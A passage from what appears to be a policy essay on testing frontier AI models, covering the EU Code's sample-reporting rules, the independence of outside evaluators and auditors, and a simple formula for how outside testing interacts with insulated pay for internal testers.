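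The Code already helps with testers who give up too early, a problem that pay rules address only indirectly. Signatories must tell the AI Office how they tried to draw out a model's abilities and what resources their testers had. They must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. But if a model succeeded at a dangerous task in 10 of 1,000 attempts, five random samples would include a success only about 5% of the time. The Office can ask for more, and 300 samples would include a success about 97% of the time.

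### How independent are outside evaluators?

Outside evaluators can depend on the company they test even though they aren't its employees. METR, which criticised Anthropic's risk report in February 2026, has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with a company, because it needs access that the company can usually refuse next time.

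An evaluator also needs a rule on its staff's personal shareholdings, because a researcher who joins from an AI company may still own shares in that company. The American ban on auditors owning shares in the companies they audit is a model for such a rule.

The White House accord may create a more familiar conflict of interest, because each company will hire its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did before the reform. International ethics rules for accountants treat a listed client that provides more than 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. A specialist firm whose only clients were the accord's six signatories, all paying equal fees, would get nearly 17% of its fees from each. A government could assign the auditors and collect the fees, but there are so few qualified evaluators that it might not have much choice.

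The EU's Code is milder. A company must explain why it chose a particular evaluator, or justify having none, and must pass on any reports as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators decide whether to publish their findings. This makes it harder for a company to hide a bad result, though the company still chooses the evaluator.

Good outside testing would reduce the need for insulated pay inside the company, because outsiders would catch some of what the company's own testers miss:

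extra dangers found = b × (1 − c)

Here b is the improvement that insulated pay would bring if nobody else tested the models, and c is the share of missed dangers that outsiders catch. In an earlier example, paying testers in cash raised the share of dangers they reported from 70% to 90%, so b was 20 percentage points. If outsiders catch half of what the testers miss, insulated pay raises the total share caught by either group from 85% to 95%, a gain of 10 points. If outsiders catch only a fifth, the gain is 16 points.

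For now, c is probably low for the dangers that matter most. Outsiders usually get less time with a model than the company's own staff, and often see it only when training is nearly finished. They also depend on the company's testers to tell them what the model has already done and which results looked strange. A tester who has played down a result, knowingly or not, may give outsiders the same mistaken impression they are supposed to catch.
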